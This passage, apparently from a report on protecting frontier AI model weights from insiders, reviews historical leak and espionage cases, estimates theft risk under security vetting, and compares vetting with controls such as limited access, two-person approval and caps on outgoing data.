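The dispute has little effect on the vetting history. Gellman was answering the summary, which barely discusses that history. The main finding on the 2011 reinvestigation came from the government's counterintelligence office, which was criticising work the government had paid for.

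Snowden's motive is harder to settle. He has said his breaking point was the testimony that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, gave to Congress in March 2013. But he had begun copying eight months earlier, which the committee treated as evidence that a workplace quarrel drove him. A colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, so both the quarrel and a principled objection to surveillance may have motivated him. An adjudicator would probably not have refused him a clearance for either.

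### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in September 2019, at 17. He received his Top Secret clearance in June 2021 and worked as a computer specialist in an intelligence unit. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), background investigators found "some negative information" about him, and the adjudicator approved him anyway under the whole-person rule.

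The inspector general did not specify that information in the report's summary, but it probably concerned an incident at his high school that local police had on record. Prosecutors wrote in court filings that the school suspended him in 2018, when he was 16, after a classmate heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs and make racial threats. His lawyers said the school let him return after a psychiatric evaluation. The police refused him a firearms permit because of the incident. He applied again in 2020, citing his position of trust with the government, and the police approved him.

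An adjudicator could reasonably have cleared Teixeira, since the incident had happened three years earlier, when he was 16. But the inspector general found indications that he could have been placed under enhanced monitoring. DCSA did not routinely share the details of investigations with military units, so his supervisors learned only that he had been approved. The inspector general thought they might have acted faster when he began to behave suspiciously if they had known more.

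Teixeira needed access to a Top Secret network to maintain it, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on it. His unit still encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, and some people believed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever they found. At night he worked on a three-person crew that mainly checked the air conditioning and answered the phones. Crew members could spend hours alone in parts of the building, and nothing limited what they printed.

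Teixeira began posting classified information in about February 2022. His colleagues first noticed him reading intelligence five or six months later, and three more incidents followed.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was reading intelligence on Top Secret sites | Someone told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was reading intelligence and taking notes | Ordered him to shred the note and stop; wrote a memo; never checked what the note contained |
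| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to cite Top Secret information | Ordered him to stop again; wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was reading intelligence again | Wrote a third memo; gave security officials a much milder account, without the memos |

The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people in Teixeira's unit understood their duty to report him and intentionally did not. Some feared that security officials would "overreact".

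The rules also made it easier to stay silent. Military instructions differed on whom to tell, and some people thought it was enough to inform a supervisor. Formal discipline required the agreement of another squadron in Maryland, so supervisors tended to write informal memos instead. Inspectors who later questioned 199 members of the wing found that 80 percent considered their security training ineffective.

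None of Jack Teixeira's supervisors knew that he was posting secrets online, and they thought he was just too curious, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people after the investigation.

The inspector general estimated that a prompt report would have shortened the leak by several months, though it would not have prevented it. A report after the second incident could have removed Teixeira's access about four months before he started posting photographs of whole documents, around January 2023. He would already have been typing out secrets for about seven months when he lost access.

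People outside Teixeira's unit discovered the leak. The documents spread from his chat group to other social media sites and then to pro-Russian military bloggers, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). FBI agents arrested him on 13 April 2023, about 14 months after his first posts. He pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act, and prosecutors asked for nearly 17 years.

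In November 2024 a federal judge sentenced Jack Teixeira to 15 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. The department put the leak at hundreds of pages, many of them Top Secret. The judge said it was "truly unfortunate" that others around him had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

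### Klaus Fuchs and Aldrich Ames

Snowden and Teixeira gave secrets to people who published them, while Klaus Fuchs and Aldrich Ames gave theirs to Moscow, which did not reveal them. Fuchs and Ames each kept spying for years.

Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union that year. British police had known since 1934 that German officials considered him a Communist, but the security service gave little weight to a report from the Nazi government. When he went to the United States to work on the bomb, the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable and did not investigate him themselves. American codebreakers eventually read Soviet messages that pointed to him, and he confessed in January 1950.

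No limit on access that still let Fuchs do his job could have stopped him, because he had helped work out the secrets he gave away. The closest equivalent at an AI company is a researcher who knows how a model was designed and trained.

Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he started selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He betrayed most of the agency's important Soviet sources, at least ten of whom were executed. His superiors knew that he drank heavily. In 1989 a colleague reported that he seemed to be living far beyond his salary. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. CIA investigators moved slowly and for a time accepted that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

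Today's automated financial checks might have exposed Ames sooner, but someone would still have had to follow up on the alert. The CIA had the information it needed about Ames's house several years before his arrest.

### Manning, Winner and Rahman

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in early 2010. Because of her emotional outbursts, her superiors had discussed leaving her behind when the unit deployed, but they were short of analysts. In Iraq, a supervisor described her instability in memos but didn't have her access suspended. She could read a huge archive of diplomatic cables, most of them unrelated to Iraq. The Army identified her in May 2010 only because she had confessed online to a hacker, who reported her. A military court sentenced her to 35 years in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

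A vetting officer would have had much less to work with in Reality Winner's case. She had been an Air Force linguist with a Top Secret clearance before she joined an NSA contractor in February 2017. Three months later she mailed The Intercept a single report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She had criticised President Trump on social media, but lawfully, as had millions of other people. The FBI arrested her within four weeks, after the journalists showed the government a copy to verify it. Records showed that only six people had printed the report. She received a prison sentence of five years and three months.

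The same kind of record would help an AI company, because a custodian who knows that any copy can be traced to a short list of people has a strong reason not to make one. It would not deter someone who, like Snowden, planned to flee the country and reveal his own name.

Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016. He began taking classified documents home in the spring of 2024, and that October two of them, about Israel's plans for a strike on Iran, appeared on Telegram. FBI agents arrested him in Cambodia in November. He pleaded guilty, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. The CIA screens recruits with polygraphs and psychological evaluations, so he had passed stricter vetting than an ordinary Top Secret clearance requires. No public record describes a warning that his managers missed.

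### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Several cases since early 2025 have involved cleared staff, and most have received little public scrutiny. Michael Schena, a State Department employee with a Top Secret clearance, began selling government information in 2022 to people he met online. The FBI arrested him in February 2025. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. One payment was $10,000 in cash, which a search of his bank records might have missed.

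In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that looks for insider threats. According to the charges, he wrote to a friendly foreign government, saying he did not share the Trump administration's values and offering it classified information. The FBI learned of the offer, and an agent posing as a foreign official arranged to collect the material. Laatsch presumably knew more than most people about how agencies detect insiders, so his case is a reason not to rely on the security team to monitor itself.

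In January 2026 the FBI arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator in Maryland who worked for a government contractor and held a Top Secret clearance. A grand jury charged him with giving classified reports to a journalist. The public charges against Laatsch and Perez-Lugones describe what they allegedly took, but not what their background investigations found.

The table covers all ten people. The last column shows the time from the first known theft or disclosure until officials identified or arrested the person.

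| Person and job | Vetting passed | What others knew or could have found | What the person took | What failed | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, physicist | British wartime checks | Reports of a Communist past | Atomic bomb research | First vetting | About 8 years |
| Ames, CIA officer | Clearance, two polygraphs while spying | Heavy drinking, sudden wealth | Identities of Soviet sources | Response to warnings | Nearly 9 years |
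| Manning, Army analyst | Top Secret clearance | Outbursts, supervisor's memos | More than 700,000 documents | Response to warnings; need to know | 4 to 5 months |
| Snowden, NSA contractor | Clearance, polygraphs, reinvestigation | CIA's entry in the shared database | Up to 1.5 million documents | Reinvestigation; limits on copying | Almost 11 months |
| Winner, NSA contractor | Top Secret clearance | Lawful political opinions | One report | No clear failure in vetting | Under 4 weeks |
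| Teixeira, Air National Guard | Top Secret clearance | Negative finding, four incidents at work | Hundreds of pages | Response to warnings; need to know | About 14 months |
| Schena, State Department | Top Secret clearance | Nothing public | Government documents, for money | Unknown | Nearly 3 years |
| Rahman, CIA analyst | Clearance and CIA screening | Nothing public | Documents on Israeli plans, and others | Unknown | About 7 months |
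| Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency (charged) | Top Secret clearance | Nothing public | Intelligence for a foreign government | Unknown | About 2 months |
| Perez-Lugones, contractor (charged) | Top Secret clearance | Nothing public | Intelligence reports | Unknown | About 3 months |

### What better vetting could have caught

Fuchs is the clearest case for better vetting. Britain had a report on his politics, and the United States did not look for one. An investigator who interviewed other German refugees could probably have confirmed his Communist past, and the wartime authorities would then have had to decide whether they needed him enough to take the risk.

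Snowden probably belongs in this group too. If the 2011 investigators had called his former CIA supervisors, they would have heard about the counselling sessions and the trip home against orders. The CIA had considered the entry on his record serious enough to refuse him access. But his record showed a quarrelsome employee, and many loyal people may have similar records. If only 1 percent of the 4.18 million people under continuous vetting did, that would be about 41,800 people, nearly all loyal. Dismissing them all would mean losing many good staff to stop one leaker.

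Teixeira's investigators found the negative information about him. Stricter adjudication might have kept him out, but it would also have excluded other people who had said alarming things at 16. A less drastic option would have been to clear him on condition that someone watched him more closely, and to tell his supervisors why.

### What acting on warnings could have caught

Ames, Manning and Teixeira all kept their access after their superiors noticed something wrong and someone recorded or reported the concern. Managers had reasons to wait, such as a shortage of analysts or an explanation that sounded plausible. A company racing to finish a model would have similar reasons to keep an engineer whose behaviour worried a colleague.

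Teixeira leaked a little at a time, so a warning after his first posts could still have prevented much of the damage. Ames did most of his damage in a single meeting in June 1985, about two months after he first approached the Soviets, by naming nearly all the CIA's important Soviet sources. Someone who copied a model's weights could also take everything at once, so a warning would be useful only if it came before the theft. The colleague's report about Ames's spending came four years after he began spying, and Teixeira's unit first noticed him months after his first posts. Manning's outbursts and Snowden's trouble at the CIA came before they took anything, but neither was a sign of theft in particular.

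### What only limits on access could have stopped

The public record contains no missed warning for Winner, Schena, Rahman, Laatsch or Perez-Lugones. On that evidence, an organisation could have stopped them only by limiting what they could reach or copy, or by catching them in the act. If so, better vetting and supervision would not have prevented these five of the ten cases.

The true share of leakers who showed no warning signs may be smaller. The warnings about Snowden and Teixeira became public because Congress and the Air Force ordered long reviews. Winner, Schena and Rahman pleaded guilty, so no trial examined what their managers had known. An inspector general who looked into Rahman's office might find memos like the ones about Teixeira.

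Limits on access would also have reduced the damage in most of the other cases. Manning did not need most of the cables, Teixeira needed none of the intelligence, and Snowden did not need to take files out of the building to do his work. This part of the evidence is encouraging for weights, because a custodian can do most jobs without taking a copy away. Limits on access are less useful for protecting research ideas, because people have to know the ideas they work on, as Fuchs did.

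### People who are missing from the table

The table includes only people who had passed some form of vetting, not those an agency turned away, so the cases can show how cleared people leak but not how often vetting prevents leaks.

The ten cases in the table don't show what share of would-be leakers vetting stops. If 100 such people applied for clearances, investigators rejected 90, and the remaining ten leaked and were caught, vetting would have stopped 90 percent of them. If only ten applied and investigators missed them all, vetting would have stopped none, but the table would be the same. The same table could also result if the questionnaire and interviews put most would-be leakers off applying.

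The table also leaves out people who have not been caught. Leaking to the press or the internet reveals the theft, and the six people here who did that were discovered within about 14 months. Spies can go undetected for longer when the recipient keeps the material secret. Fuchs and Ames went undetected for eight years or more and Schena for almost three, though Laatsch was caught quickly because the FBI learned of his first approach. A foreign government that obtained a company's weights would have good reason to stay silent, so the table probably under-represents the spies who matter most to an AI company.

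Famous cases are also unrepresentative, because they tend to involve either a huge number of documents or a dramatic motive. Agencies handle many smaller breaches by quietly withdrawing access, and those rarely reach a court. A few may have been the early stages of more serious breaches.

The CIA denied Snowden access to its information in 2010, and the public learned of that decision only because he later took the NSA's files. If the NSA had known about the database entry and also turned him away, hardly anyone would have heard of him, and nobody could have counted his exclusion as a success for vetting.

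## Estimating the risk that remains after vetting

Cases of known leakers show how vetting fails, but a company deciding whether to rely on it also needs to know how often it fails. Estimating that rate requires the number of cleared people who betrayed their access over some period and the number who held clearances during it. At least rough figures for both exist for the United States between 1990 and 2015.

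### A rate from the public record

The first number comes from a database kept by the Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). It covers Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes, including leaks to the press. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, counted 209 such people, of whom 67 began between 1990 and 2015. Thirty-seven of the 67 held a clearance when they began, 26 of them at Top Secret or above.

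The second number is an estimate, because nobody counted clearance holders across the whole government until 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* cites 3.2 million people for 1993 and 4.9 million for 2012. The federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives 4.2 million for 2015, after a peak of 5.1 million two years earlier. If the average over the 26 years was about 4 million:

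37 offenders / (26 years × 4,000,000 people) ≈ 1 in 2.8 million per year

Top Secret holders are a closer match for people who can reach weights. About 1.36 million people held that clearance at the end of the period. If the number was similar throughout, 26 offenders in 26 years is a rate of about 1 offender per 1.36 million holders per year. Even if the average number of holders was half as large, the rate would be 1 in 680,000.

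At a risk of 1 in 1.36 million per person a year, a company with 200 vetted people would wait about 6,800 years on average for one of them to betray it. That is implausibly long, and there are several reasons to think the real risk is higher.

### Why the real rate is higher

The database can include only people whose cases became public. Herbig writes that there are "undoubtedly" more cases that officials have not disclosed, and others that nobody has discovered. In 1983, for example, Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, who later worked as a lawyer for the State Department and other agencies. Prosecutors did not unseal her indictment until 2013.

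Late discoveries affect the figures for the most recent years most. Only 18 percent of the people who began spying after 1990 continued for five years or more, compared with 37 percent of those who began before 1980. Herbig calls the decline heartening, but part of it is probably not real, because someone who began in 2012 and escaped notice for ten years could not appear in a study published in 2017.

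The denominator also includes many people who had no access to classified information. Of the 4.2 million people eligible for access in October 2019, only 2.95 million had it, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). Counting only those with access raises the rate by 44 percent. Herbig also counts six offenders as having no clearance, though they had used documents or memories from earlier cleared jobs. Adding them would raise the total from 37 to 43.

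These corrections matter less than the difference in what people can access. Most clearance holders know little that a foreign government would pay for, while anyone who can copy a frontier model's weights has access to something very valuable. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, says foreign governments now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff.

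A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of Herbig's 67 offenders. The other 51 mostly volunteered or joined through friends and relatives. Suppose foreign services paid each of the company's 200 people 100 times as much attention as an average Top Secret holder. That would take only about 1.5 percent of the effort they spend on Top Secret holders. If recruitment rose in proportion and nothing else changed, the number of offenders would rise about 25-fold:

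(51 + 16 × 100) / 67 ≈ 25

That turns 1 in 1.36 million into about 1 in 55,000. If investigators also catch and name only one offender in five, the rate is about 1 in 11,000. Both multipliers are guesses, and valuable weights might attract more volunteers. But a yearly rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 seems plausible for vetted people with access to weights, and 1 in 1,000 is pessimistic but can't be ruled out.

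### The chance of at least one theft

Let p be the chance that one person steals the weights in a given year. The chance that she does not is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that none of N people steals them over T years is 1 − p multiplied by itself N × T times. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^(N×T)

For 200 people over five years, N × T is 1,000. The table gives the result for that group and others, including the invented company's 40 custodians, 440 people with direct access and 2,000 staff. All three values of p are illustrative, not measured.

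| People with access, over five years | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 440 | 2.2% | 20% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

Suppose the company is in the worst case for 200 people, with a 63 percent chance of theft. Better vetting that made everyone half as likely to steal would lower the chance to 39 percent, which is still much too high. Cutting the group to 20 people without improving the vetting would lower it to 9.5 percent, and doing both would lower it to about 5 percent.

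A company that cannot decide between the three values of p should average the risks they imply instead of planning for the middle one. If it thinks all three are equally likely, its overall risk with 200 people is the average of 1, 9.5 and 63 percent, or about 25 percent. Most of that comes from the pessimistic value.

### Which conclusions survive different inputs

The percentages change with every guess, but when p is small, the risk always depends almost entirely on the product p × N × T. Cutting the group to a tenth of its size therefore reduces the risk about as much as making each person ten times less likely to steal, whatever small value p starts at.

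N is also much easier to know than p. A company can count the accounts that can read its weights, but it can't measure how likely their owners are to steal them. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, a company with 200 such people would expect one theft every 50 years, so a decade without one would reveal almost nothing about its vetting. Even at 1 in 1,000, it would have a 37 percent chance of getting through five years without a theft.

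The advantage of a smaller group could shrink if foreign services responded to it. Suppose they make a fixed number of approaches to a company's staff each year. If only 20 people have access instead of 200, each of them gets ten times as many approaches, and the risk from recruitment may not fall at all. Let s be the share of the total risk that comes from these approaches. After a tenfold cut, the remaining risk is:

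s + (1 − s) / 10

This is less than half the original risk as long as s is below 4/9, or about 44 percent. Herbig's figures put the share at 24 percent for offenders in general, but it could easily be higher for weights. But repeated approaches to the same 20 people can succeed only if at least one of them is willing, and a group of 200 is more likely to include someone who is. Cutting N therefore probably still reduces the risk more than halving p does, but the advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

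The formula also doesn't show how unevenly the risk may be spread. If 199 people each have a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and one has a chance of 1 in 10, the company faces a 42 percent risk over five years, almost all of it from that one person. Vetting that identified and excluded her would cut the risk to about 1 percent. So vetting could reduce the risk far more than halving p would, provided her file looks different from the others.

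### How much vetting could lower the rate

There is some evidence on how selective vetting is. In 2012 the CIA denied 4.9 percent of the clearance applications it reviewed, the National Security Agency 5.7 percent and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, 5.9 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Suppose a company also turned away 5 percent of its applicants, and that this halved the average risk among the people it hired. If the average risk of all applicants is 1, the risk x of the people it turned away must satisfy:

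0.05x + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so x = 10.5

The rejected applicants would have to be 10.5 times as risky as the average applicant, and 21 times as risky as the people the company hired. That is possible, since the rejected group would include people who lied about foreign contacts or had large unexplained debts. But nobody has tested it, because rejected applicants never get access they could misuse.

Herbig's data on motives suggest that financial checks have become less useful. Money was a motive for 45 percent of the offenders who began in the 1980s but only 28 percent of those who began after 1990, and 68 percent of the recent group received no payment. If financial checks had stopped every recent offender who wanted money, 72 percent of the group would have remained. Divided loyalties, the next most common motive at 22 percent, are harder to detect with a credit report.

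### Insiders who held no clearance

Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 62 held no clearance when they began, and 21 of those relied on an accomplice who had access. For example, Gwendolyn Myers typed up the secrets that her husband brought home from the State Department, and the couple spied for Cuba for about 30 years. A company that vets only the people who can reach its weights would not check their spouses or others close to them.

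The best-known recent insiders at technology companies had no clearance either. Their cases are a rough test of whether a clearance investigation would have made a difference.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 until May 2023, he uploaded confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors have given totals ranging from more than 500 files to more than 1,000. According to the charges, which concerned these training systems, he did not take model weights.

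In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

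The government would never have given Ding a clearance, because he was not a US citizen. A company that ran the same investigation but dropped the citizenship rule would probably have hired him. In 2019 he was an engineer with a master's degree and several years at other Silicon Valley companies. Nothing public suggests that before 2022 he had any tie to the Chinese firms in the case. An adjudicator would have asked about his relatives in China, but would have asked every other Chinese engineer at Google the same question.

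Later checks would have had more evidence to examine. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Ding travelled to China in late 2022 to visit Rongshu, a start-up that had offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, and applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits technology talent. Google did not know about either company, because he had not told it.

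A rule requiring staff to report outside work would have given Google grounds to dismiss Ding, but only if someone had discovered it. Continuous vetting might have shown his trips to China, but such trips are ordinary for someone born there. Prosecutors say an intern used Ding's badge while he was away to make it seem that he was at work. Government analysts can see border records and Google can see its badge records, but neither can see the other's. An investigator who compared the two would have had strong evidence of deception.

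All these clues probably came too late to prevent Ding's first upload, on 21 May 2022. The earliest reported talks with a Chinese company were around June. An alarm on large transfers to personal cloud accounts could have caught him on the first day, regardless of what was in his file.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is still open, and no court has found that he did anything wrong. He joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. The maximum sentence is five years,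 according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

Prosecutors' allegations go beyond the charge. In a filing on 23 November, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may contain trade secrets. They also said he had frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government and has let investigators search his phone.

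In October a judge refused the Saudi engineer bail because he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November the same judge released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The week before, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing, however, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

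An investigation would almost certainly have raised questions about Alfozan. In 2023 Raed Ventures, a venture capital firm in Riyadh, named him a venture partner and described him on its website, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*. The guidelines on foreign influence and outside activities both cover that kind of role. Prosecutors also say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The public record does not show whether the contact began before OpenAI hired him. If it did, he would have had to disclose it on a questionnaire or lie.

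But an investigator can raise a question about someone without refusing them access. Many foreign-born engineers invest or advise in their home countries, and most will never bug a meeting. An investigator who saw the Raed Ventures page in 2025 would have had no evidence that Alfozan was dangerous. A sensible company might have hired him but asked him to give up the role or kept him away from its most sensitive work. Neither step would necessarily have kept him out of a conference room. If the court acquits him, the question would look much more like a false alarm.

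A clearance investigation would probably have missed Ding in 2019 and raised a question about Alfozan in 2025. Two cases are too few to estimate how often vetting succeeds, especially since one of the men may be innocent.

### How many people could read what at OpenAI

Reuters reported in November 2026 that five people familiar with OpenAI's practices had described years of internal warnings about security. According to the story, which NDTV republished, the company kept most of its code in a single shared store, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace chat service. Three people said it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the sealed-off environments where researchers test new models.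 Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the shared store does not contain its model weights or all of its code, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person familiar with the matter said a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

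Both accounts can be true because they mostly concern different things. The employees described access to code and research notes, and OpenAI's reply was about the weights and its most sensitive projects. Neither said how many people can read the weights, which is the number an outsider would most need to estimate the risk.

If 40 people at the invented company can copy the weights, all 2,000 can read the code, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing in any year, the five-year risk of theft is 2 percent for the weights and 63 percent for the code. Some of the 2,000 would have had far less vetting than the custodians of the weights, so their yearly chance of stealing would probably be higher.

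### Why one copy is enough

A stolen copy of the weights is the whole model, so a company cannot limit the damage as an agency can after a leak of documents. Such leaks are usually partial, and the agency can change codes, move agents out of danger, cancel plans that an enemy has read and protect whatever the leaker had not yet taken. Catching someone who stole weights protects only the models they had not yet reached.

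An agency protecting documents cares mainly about the total damage, so two leaks of equal size are twice as bad as one. With the weights of a single model, most of the harm may come from the first theft, so the company has to care about the chance of at least one theft, which is why the formula measures it.

The clearance system does badly by that standard. Herbig's 37 cleared offenders amount to about 1.4 a year. If 28 percent of them were stopped before they passed on any information, the same share as in the whole recent group, about one a year succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in a given year is about 64 percent. The government can tolerate this because most leaks reveal a small part of what it knows, but an AI company with one leading model could not.

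"Total loss" may be too strong. Weights lose value as better models appear, so a copy of a two-year-old model may be worth little. A foreign government that kept its copy secret would do less widespread harm than an activist who posted the weights online, so a second theft could still make things much worse. The company completely loses control over the stolen model, but the damage depends on who has the copy and how capable the model is.

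A rival government may not care which company's model it gets, so the national risk is the chance that at least one company loses its weights. Suppose five companies each have 200 people with access to similar models, and p is 1 in 10,000. Over five years, each company faces a 9.5 percent risk, but the national risk is 39 percent. If only one company halved its p, the national risk would fall to 36 percent.

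## What vetting cannot stop and which controls can

Dishonest employees are only one threat to a company's weights. Outsiders can also break in over a network, go through a supplier, trick or threaten honest staff, or pose as ordinary customers and extract the model's abilities by querying it. Vetting does little against most of these methods.

### Routes that need no disloyal employee

Remote attackers usually exploit a flaw in software or steal someone's login. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Background investigations do not check whether people install such updates.

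Attackers can get around a well-defended company through its suppliers. Thieves reached the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system. Hackers took millions of vetting files from the Office of Personnel Management using a login stolen from a subcontractor. An AI company depends on chip makers, cloud providers and a great deal of outside code. Thiergart and colleagues would put two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between secure sites, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic.

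Spies can also use honest staff. RAND points out that a recruiter doesn't have to reveal whom he works for. He could pose as a campaigner for openness and get help from an engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive, without her knowing that a foreign government wanted it. Vetting is less useful against deception than against threats to staff, because an investigator can learn which employees have relatives within reach of a hostile state. The colleagues who let Snowden use their credentials worked for the same agency and had presumably passed similar checks.

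Customers can imitate a public model through distillation, but that does not give them its weights. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have also extracted a small share of an OpenAI model's weights by querying it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that cryptographers know from decades of trial and error that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without exposing it. Nobody can yet give the same assurance about an AI model connected to the internet.

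### How many of the routes vetting touches

RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. The table gives an estimate of how many clearance-level vetting could hinder, generously assuming that the vetting also covers cleaners, technicians and vendors' staff.

| Category | Routes | Routes that vetting could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 |
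| Stealing or guessing logins | 4 | 0 |
| Breaking the access-control system itself | 4 | 0 |
| Going around the main defences, for example through a less secure copy | 3 | 0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 0 |
| Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping and leaked signals | 3 | 0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 2: entry to sensitive systems, planted devices |
| Supply chain | 3 | 1: vendors with access to information |
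| Human intelligence | 5 | 3: bribery, extortion, planted job candidates |
| Total | 38 | 6 |

Six of 38 is 16 percent. If the company vetted only its own employees, the share would be three of 38, or 8 percent. Staff vetting would normally miss the other two human-intelligence routes, in which investors gain leverage over the company or managers agree to give an outsider access.

The draft SL5 standard has a similar balance, with only three of its 43 controls directly concerning personnel security. Four others depend partly on knowing who people are: the insider-threat programme, escorts in secure rooms, two-person approval and the screening of suppliers' developers.

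Neither count measures risk, because each gives a military takeover of a data centre the same weight as a bribe. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and an insider can make many of the other attacks easier. But RAND also warned that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If a company faces a 10 percent risk of theft by insiders over five years and a 30 percent risk from everything else, its total risk is 37 percent. Vetting that halved the insider risk would lower the total only to 33.5 percent.

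### Controls that do not depend on loyalty

Other controls limit what a person can do with the weights, whatever that person intends. The table applies three of them, one after another, to the invented company, where 440 people can reach the weights.

| Arrangement | Who could copy a model's weights |
|---|---|
| Researchers work on the weights directly | Any one of 440 people |
| The weights stay on a few machines, and researchers use them through interfaces that resist copying | Any one of 40 custodians |
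| Need to know also applies, with the custodians divided evenly among four models | Any one of 10 custodians for each model |
| Two people must also approve any transfer | Two of those 10, acting together |

Keeping the weights on a few machines makes the largest difference. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. Each such laptop adds a person the company must trust and a machine it must defend.

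Need-to-know access limits what each custodian could steal, but it does not reduce the number of custodians. A custodian of one of the four models could not steal the other three.

Two-person authorisation prevents anyone from completing a sensitive operation alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it by dividing a cryptographic key so that each person holds only part of it. If each of the 40 custodians has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a thief in any year, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one does so within five years, but only about a 0.4 percent chance that two do so in the same year during that period. The 0.4 percent figure assumes that custodians act independently and never approve a dishonest request by mistake. If one thief in ten could trick a colleague into approving the transfer, the risk would rise to about 2 percent.

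A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. If hardware allowed only one megabit a second to leave the machines that store a one-terabyte model, a full copy would take months:

8,000,000 megabits / 1 megabit per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The same limit would let out roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for about 600 people to use the model at once. A thief would need the whole connection for three months, or less for a compressed copy, and colleagues would notice that the model had stopped answering. The limit suits internal use better than a public service, which may send out so much text that a copy of the weights could leave in hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it.

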